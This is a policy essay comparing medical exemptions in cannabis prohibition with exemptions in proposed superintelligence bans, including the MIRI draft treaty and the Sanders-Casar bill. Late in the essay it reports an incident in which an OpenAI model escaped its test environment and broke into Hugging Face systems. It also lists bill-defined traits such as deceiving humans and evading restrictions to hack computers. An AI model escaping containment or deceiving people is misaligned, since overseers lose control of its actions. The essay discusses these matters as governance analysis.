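Thailand went from a medical exemption to open sale and back in under seven years. Its military-appointed legislature legalized medical cannabis in December 2018. In the 2019 election, the Bhumjaithai party promised to let households grow cannabis for income, and its leader, Anutin Charnvirakul, became health minister. In June 2022, an order from his ministry took cannabis off the narcotics list, except for extracts with more than 0.2% THC.

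Anutin insisted that the policy was for medicine and health. But parliament never passed the law meant to govern the trade. Thousands of shops opened, and almost any adult could buy from them. Later in 2022 the ministry banned sales to people under 20 and to pregnant women, but it did not restrict recreational sales to anyone else.

Thailand went from a medical exemption to what amounted to repeal in three and a half years, and the same party pushed for both. A minister with farming constituents had the power to change the narcotics list, and his partners in government could not agree on what should replace the old rules. The medical exemption gave the policy a respectable name and an administrative starting point. This differs from the mechanism Kilmer and MacCoun propose for American states, in which voters first get used to patients and then vote for recreational use.

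A minister could also reverse it. Bhumjaithai left the governing coalition in June 2025, and within days a health minister from a rival party ordered shops to sell cannabis flower only on prescription, for up to 30 days' use. He did not return the plant to the narcotics list, so the penalties remained fairly light. Anutin became prime minister that September, and the prescription rule was still in force at the end of the year.

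Massachusetts voters refused to return to a medical-only market eight years after the shops opened. Thailand's government made that change after three years, without a referendum, and no proper statute had ever covered the trade there. A government can evidently return to a medical exemption if it acts early and does not need a referendum.

### The federal order of April 2026

The United States government made its own medical exemption on April 23, 2026. An order signed by Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche moved two kinds of cannabis from Schedule I to Schedule III: FDA-approved drugs that contain it, and cannabis covered by a state medical license. Everything else, including adult-use cannabis, stays in Schedule I, according to the law firm Taft's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*.

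The order combines a product-based exemption for approved drugs with a purpose-based one for medical marijuana. An approved drug has a known composition and has passed clinical trials. But Dickinson Wright's *DEA Final Order Creates Federal Pathway for Medical Marijuana* points out that the DEA did not identify a chemically distinct "medical marijuana". The same plant therefore falls under different rules depending only on the legal channel it passes through.

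The government normally has to weigh eight factors in a formal process before it moves a drug between schedules. Blanche avoided this by using a power to schedule drugs as international treaties require. Under the new system, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), a state-licensed grower, manufacturer or shop applies to the DEA for registration. Those that applied within 60 days of the order's publication could keep operating while they waited, and the DEA had six months to decide. Patients need only the certificate their state already uses, although other Schedule III medicines require a prescription. To satisfy one of the treaties, the government has to buy the harvest and sell it back at a nominal price.

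For most businesses, the attraction of Schedule III status is lower taxes. Section 280E of the federal tax code bars companies that traffic in Schedule I or II drugs from deducting ordinary expenses such as rent. Suppose a shop sells $1 million of cannabis a year that cost it $600,000, and spends another $300,000 on rent and wages. Its pre-tax profit is $100,000, so at the 21% corporate rate it would normally owe $21,000. Under Section 280E it can subtract the cost of the cannabis but not the rent and wages, so it is taxed on $400,000 and owes $84,000. Schedule III status would therefore save the shop $63,000 a year, more than half its pre-tax profit.

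### Shops that serve patients and everyone else

The DEA issued its first registrations on October 30, 2026, to more than 900 dispensaries in Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, South Dakota, Texas, Virginia and West Virginia. Nearly 7,000 other businesses had applied, according to *DEA approvals could bring big tax benefits for medical marijuana businesses* (Johnson, 2026). The DEA had started in states where medical shops served only patients. Six of the seven have not legalized adult use, and Virginia did so without licensing shops at the time.

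The DEA turned down businesses elsewhere, in states that let one business hold both medical and recreational licenses. The first public sign of these refusals was an order sent to a Minnesota company, Angell (2026) reported in *DEA Refuses To Approve Marijuana Businesses*. By November 11, the DEA had rejected applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C., according to Angell (2026) in *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*.

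A shop that sells both medical and recreational cannabis faces a difficult choice about whether to register with the DEA. Many states, like Colorado, merged the two systems after legalizing recreational use, and a single harvest may supply both patients and recreational customers. Before the order, federal agents largely left both kinds of sale alone. A registered shop operates under the DEA's direct supervision, and Dickinson Wright's *Medical Cannabis Rescheduling* asks whether a business that cannot separate its medical sales from its recreational sales can register at all. Applicants must also provide the Social Security numbers of employees who handle the medical product. If those employees also sell recreational cannabis, which is a federal crime, the company has identified them to a federal agency.

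The DEA then told registered businesses and applicants to "establish compliant supply chains" by November 29, according to *First DEA medical marijuana registrations issued* (Roberts, 2026), presumably meaning they should trade only with one another. In *DEA's Approach To Marijuana Rescheduling Is Creating Deep Uncertainty* (2026), Gillian Schauer of the Cannabis Regulators Association, which represents state officials, warned that many states would not have enough growers, manufacturers and shops to sustain either a federal market or a state-only one. Schauer is a critic of the policy, but simple arithmetic supports the concern. If a small state has ten growers and only three register, registered shops can choose from three suppliers and other shops from seven, when all of them used to have ten.

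Businesses have begun to resist the DEA's restrictions. A Pennsylvania company filed the third lawsuit against them on November 23 (Angell, 2026, *DEA's Medical Marijuana Business Restrictions Under Rescheduling*). Ohio's main industry group has advised its members to withdraw their applications (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Businesses Should Withdraw Applications For Federal Registration Due To DEA Rules*). Three Republican-led states have backed the businesses in court, arguing that the restrictions will hurt patients and state programs (Angell, 2026, *GOP-Led States Take Marijuana Businesses' Side In Legal Challenge*). Few Republican officials would have defended cannabis sellers in 1996, but these officials are defending a medical program, a position compatible with a ban on recreational use.

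Some opponents also want the order struck down entirely. Smart Approaches to Marijuana, which campaigns against legalization, asked a federal appeals court to do this in its *Petition for Review* (2026). So did MMJ BioPharma Labs (2026), a company that has spent years trying to develop cannabis drugs through the FDA. It has a commercial reason to object when the government gives its competitors Schedule III status without clinical trials.

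### What would count for or against the wedge claim

Along with the April order, the Justice Department announced a hearing to consider moving all cannabis to Schedule III. Dickinson Wright's *DEA Registration Window Closes, Questions Remain Open* gives the hearing dates as June 29 to July 15, 2026. The administration was still seeking the wider change at the end of October, according to Johnson.

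If the government reschedules all cannabis within a year or two of the medical exemption, that sequence would be poor evidence for the wedge claim, because the broader plan is older than the exemption. Federal health officials recommended Schedule III for all cannabis in 2023, and the Justice Department proposed it in May 2024. Rescheduling also would not repeal the ban. Recreational sales would remain a federal crime, as the Congressional Research Service points out, although Section 280E would no longer apply to adult-use shops.

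Better evidence would come from states where cannabis is still only for patients. The DEA now registers medical shops but rejects those that also sell for recreation, which gives medical companies a new reason to prefer the ban. Trulieve, which paid for most of Florida's adult-use campaign in 2024, now has federal registration. It could lose that registration and the accompanying tax relief if Florida legalized adult use and it served both markets. If Trulieve and companies like it stop paying for adult-use campaigns, or start paying to defeat them, that would support the opposing theory that exempted suppliers protect a ban, which has so far lacked support. If they keep paying for legalization even though it would mean losing their federal status, that would be stronger evidence for the wedge claim than their donations in 2024, when they had much less to lose.

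This test will work only while the two markets stay under different federal rules. If all cannabis moves to Schedule III, or a court strikes down the DEA's restrictions, the companies will have little reason to choose between patients and other customers, and their donations will again be hard to interpret. Legislators' votes would still be informative. The wedge claim would gain support if members of Congress who had opposed legalization changed sides sooner in states with registered shops than in equally conservative states without them. If members from states with shops defend their medical programs but keep voting against adult use, as the three states' brief suggests they might, the federal exemption will have made medical cannabis safer and left the rest of the ban unchanged.

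## Medical and narrow-AI exemptions in proposed AI bans

People who want to ban superintelligence mostly expect medical AI to remain legal, but few of them rely on a medical exemption. They define the banned systems by size or breadth of ability, and most medical models are small or specialized enough to fall outside the definition. This resembles the product-based exemptions for low-THC oils. Two proposals also include explicit but conditional exceptions for biology or medicine.

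### Exceptions for biology and medicine

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. A training run fits a model to data, and larger runs generally produce more capable models. In his TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use for training. The ceiling would fall as developers learned to get more from the same computing power.

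Governments and militaries would get no exception. Yudkowsky wrote that he might allow one for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, if developers did not train it on internet text or to the point where it started talking or planning. But he would drop this exception if it was "remotely complicating the issue".

Yudkowsky's exception depends partly on purpose, because the model has to be for biology. The other conditions describe the model itself and make the exception much narrower. A company could not keep a chatbot by promising to ask it only about cancer. Inspectors could check fairly easily whether the training data included web pages, but would find it harder to tell whether a model had begun to plan. Yudkowsky did not say who would make that judgment, though a magazine essay did not need that much detail.

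Researchers at MIRI later drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training and research until developers could build superintelligence safely. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anyone planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it beforehand to a new international body, which could monitor or stop it. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model, so a laboratory could still adapt a general model to chemistry if it stayed within that limit.

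Under the draft, the international body's executive council could vote by a two-thirds majority to allow supervised runs above these limits in fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, if the body's director-general considered the field safe. The council could also make approval the default for medical runs in the reporting range. The exemption is based on purpose, so two runs of the same size would fall under different rules depending on the model's intended use. It is much harder to use than California's catch-all clause, because a drug company would need the support of two thirds of an international council.

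The treaty proposed by MIRI's researchers would also restrict research, including work that makes AI training more efficient or compliance harder to verify. A hospital laboratory could use known methods to train a small model that reads scans. But if it discovered a much more efficient way to train models in general, the restrictions could cover that discovery, even if the laboratory's aims were purely medical.

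### Keeping narrow systems outside the ban

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes the fullest case for defining the ban so that medicine needs no exemption. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (competence at many kinds of task) and intelligence (high skill at those tasks). He thinks systems that lack at least one of the three can remain tools under human control and still deliver most of what people want from AI, including medical progress. He would therefore ban superhuman general systems and let development of narrower ones continue.

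Aguirre proposes stricter rules as a system acquires more of the three properties. Systems weak in all three would face no special safety requirements. Developers of systems strong in one or two would have to meet standards that depend on the risk. Developers of systems strong in all three would have to demonstrate safety to a very high standard and would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. He also proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ operations for training and a limit on how fast a system may compute when it runs. Raising either limit would require an international agreement.

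His approach is product-based, but autonomy depends partly on the user. A company can buy a general model that answers questions about chemistry, connect it to laboratory robots and let it run experiments overnight. Without retraining the model, the company has built a more autonomous system than the one it bought. A regulator who classified the model only when it went on sale would miss this change.

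### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on less capable but still advanced AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's own text makes the first test stricter, requiring the system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would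 pause AI and jail violators*.

The difference matters for general models. A model that equals human experts at 40 of 100 kinds of work and is worse at the other 60 arguably matches them across a broad range, but it does not beat them at most tasks. A model that only predicts protein structures meets neither version of the test, however much better it is than any biologist at that task, so it needs no medical exemption from this part of the ban.

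The words "easily be modified" would also make a purpose-based exemption hard to fit into the summary's definition. A developer could instruct a general model to answer only medical questions, but anyone who could remove that instruction would restore the general model. By contrast, nobody can easily modify a protein-structure model to do legal work or write software.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, Stan reports. It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

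Sanders and Casar list no exemption for medicine or research in their one-page summary, though the full bill could contain one. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomed the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". He seems to expect medical AI to continue because much of it falls below the bill's thresholds. The thresholds would protect a hospital's AI scan reader, but not a drug company that wanted to train a medical model with more than 10²⁵ operations during the pause.

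### One dangerous trait would be enough

The part of the bill most likely to affect medical AI applies to systems that are not superintelligent. No person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

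- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models. It cites the sponsors' statement in their September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". It also objects that people could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

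If the magazine is right about current models, drug companies and hospitals would also lose the ones they use. The ban covers possession, so a hospital that ran its own copy of a general model would break the law even if it used the model only to summarize patient records. A medical charity could break the law by funding such a model. An ordinary purpose-based exemption would let the hospital defend itself by pointing to its medical use, but Sanders and Casar describe no such defense.

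Some specialized medical models could also be at risk, because the weapons trait does not require general ability. Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an example in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company used AI to design drug molecules, and its software normally penalized toxicity. For a test, they made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The software could not outthink people in most domains, but a prosecutor could argue that it helps to design chemical weapons.

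A sensible department would probably read the trait more narrowly, since much chemistry software could help a skilled poisoner a little. Under the sponsors' plan, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a medical model by removing the offending capability. That would be harder for Urbina's software, because it used the same information about toxicity to find poisons and to avoid them.

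The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill could leave most medical AI legal without an exemption, because predicting protein structures or testing drugs does not build better AI. However, a general model that a drug company uses for chemistry may also be able to do AI research. The company could keep using that model only if the bill banned recursive self-improvement itself and not every system capable of it. When asked how the narrower ban would work, Casar pointed to the September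 bill, which, according to Reason, mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

### Who would decide, and who could move the limits

The proposals differ more in who would control the boundary than in where they first draw it.

| Proposal | What keeps medical AI legal | Type | Who decides borderline cases | Who can change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay | A possible exception for biology models that cannot talk or plan | Mixed, mostly product-based | Not specified | Not specified, but the ceiling should fall over time |
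| MIRI's draft agreement | Small training runs are legal, and the council may permit larger medical ones | Product-based limits with a purpose-based exemption | The new international body | The same body, under the treaty's procedures |
| Aguirre's essay | Narrow or closely supervised systems face lighter rules | Product-based | National regulators | Governments, by international agreement for the hard limits |
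| Sanders and Casar's bill | Narrow systems without a precursor trait fall outside the ban | Product-based | The new department, and courts in criminal cases | Congress for the definitions in the act, and the department for its own rules |

MIRI's researchers would let one body both change the thresholds and grant exceptions to them, so it could tighten the limits quickly if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. Under the American bill, Congress would have to amend the act to tighten a definition that proved too loose, as it eventually did with hemp. The department could move faster on matters the act left to its rules, with technical advice from a board of AI experts.

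### Two models under the four proposals

A drug company might use two AI models. The first predicts the shapes of proteins and learned from protein data alone. Its training took 4 × 10²² operations, about what the research group Epoch AI estimates for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. The second is a general model that learned from internet text and can read papers, suggest compounds and plan experiments. Its training took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the figure Meta gave for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and many newer models have used more.

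| Proposal | Protein-structure model | General model used for drug discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay | Allowed, if the biology exception survives or the model is below the ceiling | New training banned, because the model learned from internet text and can plan |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Allowed, but the developer must report the training run first | New training banned at 40 times the limit, unless the council makes a medical exception |
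| Aguirre's essay | Allowed under fairly light rules | Allowed under stricter rules, and strictest if it works without supervision |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Allowed, unless it helps to design weapons | New training paused, then allowed only with federal approval, and banned outright if it has a precursor trait |

All four proposals would probably allow the protein model. Only Aguirre's would let a company keep training general models like the second one without a halt or a special exception. The second model's medical use formally matters only under MIRI's draft, where the council could make an exception because of it.

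A company that already had the general model might be able to keep using it. MIRI's researchers want to preserve access to safe, current AI applications. But they published their draft treaty in November 2025, and developers have trained much stronger models since. Countries that signed such a treaty now would have to decide which of those models to keep.

The protein model is an easy case partly because it is small. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, can help predict whether a mutation causes disease. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, by a common rule of thumb. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion units of DNA, so its training took about 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion operations, or 2.2 × 10²⁴.

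That is more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft, so a company could not train a similar model without the council's permission. It is less than a quarter of the amount that would trigger the American pause. Evo 2 also appears to meet Yudkowsky's conditions, since it works only on biology and was not trained on internet text or taught to converse. His exception, which he made in an essay demanding a complete shutdown, would therefore allow a medical research model that his institute's later draft would ban by default.

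The American bill might still ban Evo 2 because of the weapons trait. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data, partly to make the model less useful for designing dangerous ones. A regulator would have to decide whether that was enough, and whether someone could undo it by training the model further on the missing viruses.

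## Which cannabis mechanisms would operate under an AI ban

Writers have compared AI with cannabis before. A trade op-ed, mg Magazine's *Notes From the Other New Industry*, describes the two industries as "running the same play, twenty years apart" and is mostly about how investors treat them. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* compares the difficulty of hiding a rogue AI operation to that of hiding a big marijuana growhouse. But nobody appears to have asked in print whether a medical exemption would do to an AI ban what it may have done to cannabis prohibition, so critics have not yet had a chance to challenge the comparison below.

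The table covers Kilmer and MacCoun's five channels and adds the appeal of sympathetic patients.

| Mechanism | What happened with cannabis | Does the condition hold for AI? | Which way the difference cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic beneficiaries | Patients won votes that recreational users could not | Yes, but most are future patients whom nobody can name | Toward widening, if general models help patients more than narrow ones |
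| Attitude change | Support for legalization rose, though not clearly because of exemptions | Partly, since most exempt systems would differ in kind from the banned ones | Toward a stable ban, unless people lump all AI together |
| An industry that gains from widening | Exemptions created shops and growers, and some paid for adult-use campaigns | Yes, and the companies are already large | Toward widening, though the exemption itself adds less to the pressure |
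| Evidence that calms fears | Medical states produced years of data | Barely, since safe medical tools don't test the main fear | Toward a stable ban, unless quiet years reassure people anyway |
| Tolerance by a higher authority | Federal agencies mostly left state markets alone | The American pattern is closer to the reverse | Toward sudden collapse instead of gradual erosion |
| Direct votes | Voters passed most of the early laws | No, for a federal law or a treaty | Against repeal by the public, but not against widening by officials |

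### Patients, present and future

Cannabis patients could say that the drug had already helped them, and the police arrested some of them for using it. An AI ban would produce few defendants like Robert Randall. Its most sympathetic victims would be people who die waiting for a drug that nobody has designed yet. A campaign couldn't put them in a television advertisement, because nobody would know who they are. But they could far outnumber all the cannabis patients there ever were, and most voters can imagine being in their position.

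Opponents of a ban already appeal to these patients. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro of ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, listed faster "medical breakthroughs" first among the benefits more capable AI could bring. Three weeks later, Casar said he hoped AI would still deliver "medical breakthroughs" under the bill.

An exemption answers this argument only if the exempted systems do most of what patients need. Marinol, a legal form of THC, did not, so AIDS patients kept campaigning for cannabis. Narrow medical AI could also fall short. Few patients will miss the banned systems if protein models and scan readers produce a steady flow of treatments. But if a general model could find a cure years sooner, patients' groups will ask for access to that model, and keeping the ban will mean refusing them.

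In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, reports that researchers across the university, including in drug discovery and medical care, told him AI was revolutionizing their fields. Kaplan presents this as a reason not to ban superintelligence, but he also says the gains came from the current early wave of AI systems. His colleagues would therefore have kept all of these gains so far under a ban that left those systems in use, though it is harder to say what they would lose later.

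### The same plant or a different machine

The most important difference between the two cases is that cannabis patients and recreational users wanted the same plant. A voter who saw a neighbor use medical cannabis for years without obvious harm learned something about the drug recreational users were taking. A protein model's good record is almost no evidence of whether anyone could control a system that outthinks people in most fields. If an AI ban exempts only narrow systems, familiarity with them gives people little reason to accept the banned ones.

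People may still generalize from one kind of AI to another. In Mikos and Kam's experiment, the word "medical" made people less likely to think that marijuana impairs driving, although the drug is the same. The names for AI are also becoming less precise. Roll Call reported that President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. If that usage catches on, voters who are grateful for AI that reads hospital scans may think a superintelligence ban would take it away.

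The cannabis comparison fits much better where an exemption covers large general models trained for medicine, as the exception in MIRI's draft could. Such a model would be the same kind of system the ban prohibits. Anyone who obtained a copy could use it for non-medical work, much as a patient could give medical cannabis to someone else.

Public opinion also has a different starting point. In 1995, 25% of Americans wanted marijuana to be legal. In *Superintelligence*, a debate Cognitive Revolution published in late 2025, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute cited a poll in which 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure probably overstates support for prohibition, because Tegmark favors a ban and the word "race" makes a negative answer more likely. Still, opinion would have to change a lot before voters demanded repeal.

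Tegmark's institute also wants repeal to depend on more than public opinion. Its October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. Majority support was enough to end a cannabis ban in most states with ballot initiatives. Under the statement's terms, the AI ban would stand until scientists agreed, even if medical AI led the entire public to support repeal. A legislature could still ignore those terms if enough voters wanted it to.

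Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast that republished the debate, signed the statement and says he is "more passionate than ever about AI doctors". He is the AI counterpart of the medical-only voter in Volokh's example. Nobody has measured how many people share his position, or how firmly they would hold it if a general model turned out to work better for medicine than a medical-only one.

### Companies that came before the ban

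Colorado's medical exemption created a legal cannabis industry where there had barely been one. In RAND's *Your Questions About Marijuana Legalization, Answered* (2016), Kilmer said he understood why cautious people worried about creating a commercial industry that would "eventually fight regulation and taxation". The AI industry already exists, so it can fight a ban before and after it passes, whether or not medicine is exempt.

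An exemption would therefore add less political power than it did for cannabis, and it might even divide the industry. A company that sells only diagnostic software would benefit if the government banned the general models that compete with it, just as a licensed medical grower can benefit from a ban on everyone else's cannabis. But some companies, such as Google DeepMind, develop both specialized systems like AlphaFold and general models. They would be like a cannabis company with a small medical business and a large recreational one that it can't open until the law changes. Florida's largest medical cannabis company paid for most of that state's adult-use campaign, and these AI companies would have a similar reason to fund a campaign against the ban.

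Legislators could try to separate the two businesses, as the DEA has done by refusing to register shops that also sell recreational cannabis. They could also let only public or nonprofit laboratories train exempt models, so that no shareholder would profit from widening the exemption. Kilmer recommends something similar for cannabis, and thinks people overlook the many options between prohibition and a for-profit market. Removing the profit may reduce lobbying but concentrate power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who debated Tegmark, argued that if only a specially approved group may work on the most powerful AI, that group has a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel".

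The AI industry is also not fully united. As Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Several company leaders have called for more government oversight, which is far short of a ban on their most ambitious products.

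### What a good safety record would prove

When Maryland was about to become the 21st medical cannabis state, the psychologist Mitch Earleywine wrote that medical laws had helped very sick people without increasing teenage use. He added that the laws appeared to reduce traffic deaths, perhaps because people drank less. He connected findings like these with a Pew poll in which 52% of people supported legalization. Whether or not these findings hold up, researchers could test the fears they address, because teenage cannabis use and car crashes are common enough that a few years of medical sales produce plenty of data.

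The greatest fear about superintelligence is a single catastrophe. Suppose the projects allowed under an exemption have a 2% chance of causing one each year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Such a decade would be nearly as likely with that risk as with no risk, so it should reassure people very little. But politicians who want to widen the exemption would surely cite it.

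Near misses may not settle the argument either. Kaplan discusses an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He finds the incident reassuring because OpenAI had turned off safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks. The model then finished its task and reported the results, which also reassures him. Someone more worried about AI would point out that OpenAI had expected the environment to contain the model.

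### One leak could be enough

If 1% of Colorado's patients at the registry's peak had each supplied one friend who was not a patient, about 1,300 more people would have had cannabis, making the ban slightly less effective. But a single prohibited AI system might do all the harm that an AI ban is meant to prevent.

Suppose a ban has a 60% chance of staying in force and exempts 100 medical projects, each with an independent 0.5% chance of producing a system the ban should have stopped. The chance that none of them does is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the ban has a roughly 36% chance (0.60 × 0.61) of both surviving and working. If officials widen the exemption to 150 projects, that chance falls to about 28%, even though the law is no more likely to be repealed.

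With cannabis, whether exemptions widened is a separate question from whether they led to repeal, because a state with many patients can still partly keep the drug from other people. Under an AI ban, this distinction would matter little if one leak were enough to cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent. Oklahoma's voters kept the ban despite a very broad exemption, but the same outcome for AI would not be reassuring. The calculation assumes that nobody could find a prohibited system and shut it down in time. If inspectors usually could, an AI leak would be more like a cannabis leak.

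### Washington, treaties and the ballot

State governments undid cannabis prohibition while the federal government kept its ban but mostly tolerated the state laws. On AI, American states have tended to be stricter than the federal government. A 2025 budget bill would have barred them from regulating AI for ten years. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected that Congress had put federal rules in place when it overrode state rules before, as in aviation and medical device safety, but had almost none to offer for AI. The Senate removed the provision. ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) called the removal a major setback.

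If Congress banned superintelligence, a state could do little to undermine the ban. The federal government relied on local police to enforce the cannabis ban against millions of users, but a large AI training run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Federal inspectors could monitor a small number of such sites without a state's cooperation, at least until developers learned to train dangerous models on less equipment.

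An AI ban would more likely start to weaken because a president didn't enforce the law or a country left a treaty. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. Idaho has kept its cannabis ban even though twenty-four states have lifted theirs, but if the United States or China abandoned a joint AI ban, the other would have little reason to keep it.

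Voters would also have fewer ways to intervene, because Americans cannot put a federal law or a treaty to a national vote. This is probably the clearest way an AI ban would be safer from repeal than cannabis prohibition. But an exemption can widen without a public vote. Texas lawmakers widened their cannabis exemption three times without an initiative, and Thailand's health ministry went much further with a single order. MIRI's researchers propose a whitelist of permitted training methods that officials would update over time. It could grow much as a list of qualifying conditions does, through additions that each look reasonable, though larger medical training runs would still need a two-thirds vote.

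### The case against exceptions

People who oppose exceptions to an AI ban think nobody should train a powerful general system, even for a good purpose. They don't object to narrower work, and MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* encourages research on medical diagnosis that does not advance general abilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's main argument for a research ban is that some leaks are permanent. *Why a research ban?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that one 2017 paper made it practical to train today's language models on specialized commercial chips. It argues that if another discovery let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, efforts to prevent superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. A medical laboratory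 could make that discovery by accident, and a government couldn't reverse it the way Montana shrank its registry of medical cannabis patients.

Kaplan says that no clear test separates research that leads to superintelligence from other advanced AI research, so an effective ban would have to stop all of it and withdraw the leading models. He thinks this shows that the proposal is defective. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could accept his reasoning and conclude that the ban should be that broad.

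Cannabis also gives some reason to doubt that officials would police a medical exception well. Colorado denied almost no applications to its early registry. Officials reviewing a medical AI project would often find it easier to approve it than to refuse, because they would know roughly how many patients it might help, the danger would be speculative, and the applicant would understand the technology better than they do.

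### The case for exempting medicine

Critics of a ban reply that the dangerous and beneficial abilities are often the same. Kaplan's example is an AI that can design both a deadly virus and a vaccine against it, perhaps even a universal one. A government that bans the system to prevent the virus also loses the vaccine. Exempting only narrow AI doesn't solve this problem, as Urbina's drug-design software showed.

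Ball doubts that legislators could define superintelligence in a way that spares the AI people want. He imagines an AI that has solved the open problems in mathematics, sped up many sciences and become a better lawyer and programmer than any human, without threatening anybody. Most definitions of superintelligence would cover this system, so he thinks the ban would deprive people of something wonderful. Models have come much closer to his description since he wrote it.

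Tegmark answers that the law need not define superintelligence. He would require AI developers to show independent experts that a powerful system's benefits outweigh its harms, as drug companies must for medicines. No one would need a medical exemption, because regulators would weigh medical benefits in every decision. Labenz signed the call for a ban, but he is uneasy about an FDA for AI because he believes patients should have a right to try unproven medicines. His objection is part of the tradition of medical freedom that Grossman found behind much of the support for medical cannabis. It suggests that people who sincerely fear superintelligence could demand wider access.

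Whether a ban that slows medicine should pass depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. Suppose a ban delays by one year treatments that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, so 6 million more people die. Suppose it also eliminates the risk of AI killing all 8 billion people. On average, the ban then prevents more deaths than it causes if that risk would otherwise be above 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075%.

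When the moderator pressed Ball for a probability of doom, he said 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the figure up because he considers the concept unserious. At 0.01%, the ban saves an average of 800,000 lives, but 6 million people die because treatments are delayed. Labenz could see no argument that would bring his own estimate below 1%, and at 1% the ban saves an average of 80 million. An exemption that preserved half of the delayed treatments without adding any risk would lower the break-even point from 0.075% to about 0.04%. That would change whether the ban saves lives overall only for people whose estimates lie between those two figures, and neither Ball's nor Labenz's does.

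Medical losses would also accumulate for as long as the ban lasted. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points to the moratoriums on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit, and says it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them. Cloning also shows that a ban can coexist with a medical exemption for a quarter of a century. Britain has allowed regulators to license the cloning of human embryos for medical research since 2001, and it still prohibits cloning to produce a child. But few people want a cloned child, and no large industry is waiting to supply one. Superintelligence is much more like cannabis in having both strong demand and an industry ready to meet it.

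### When an exemption would be worth the risk

An American ban on superintelligence has poor prospects. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill will probably lapse in January 2027. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Its chief executive did not say that a medical exemption would win him over, so we can only guess how many supporters an exemption would gain.

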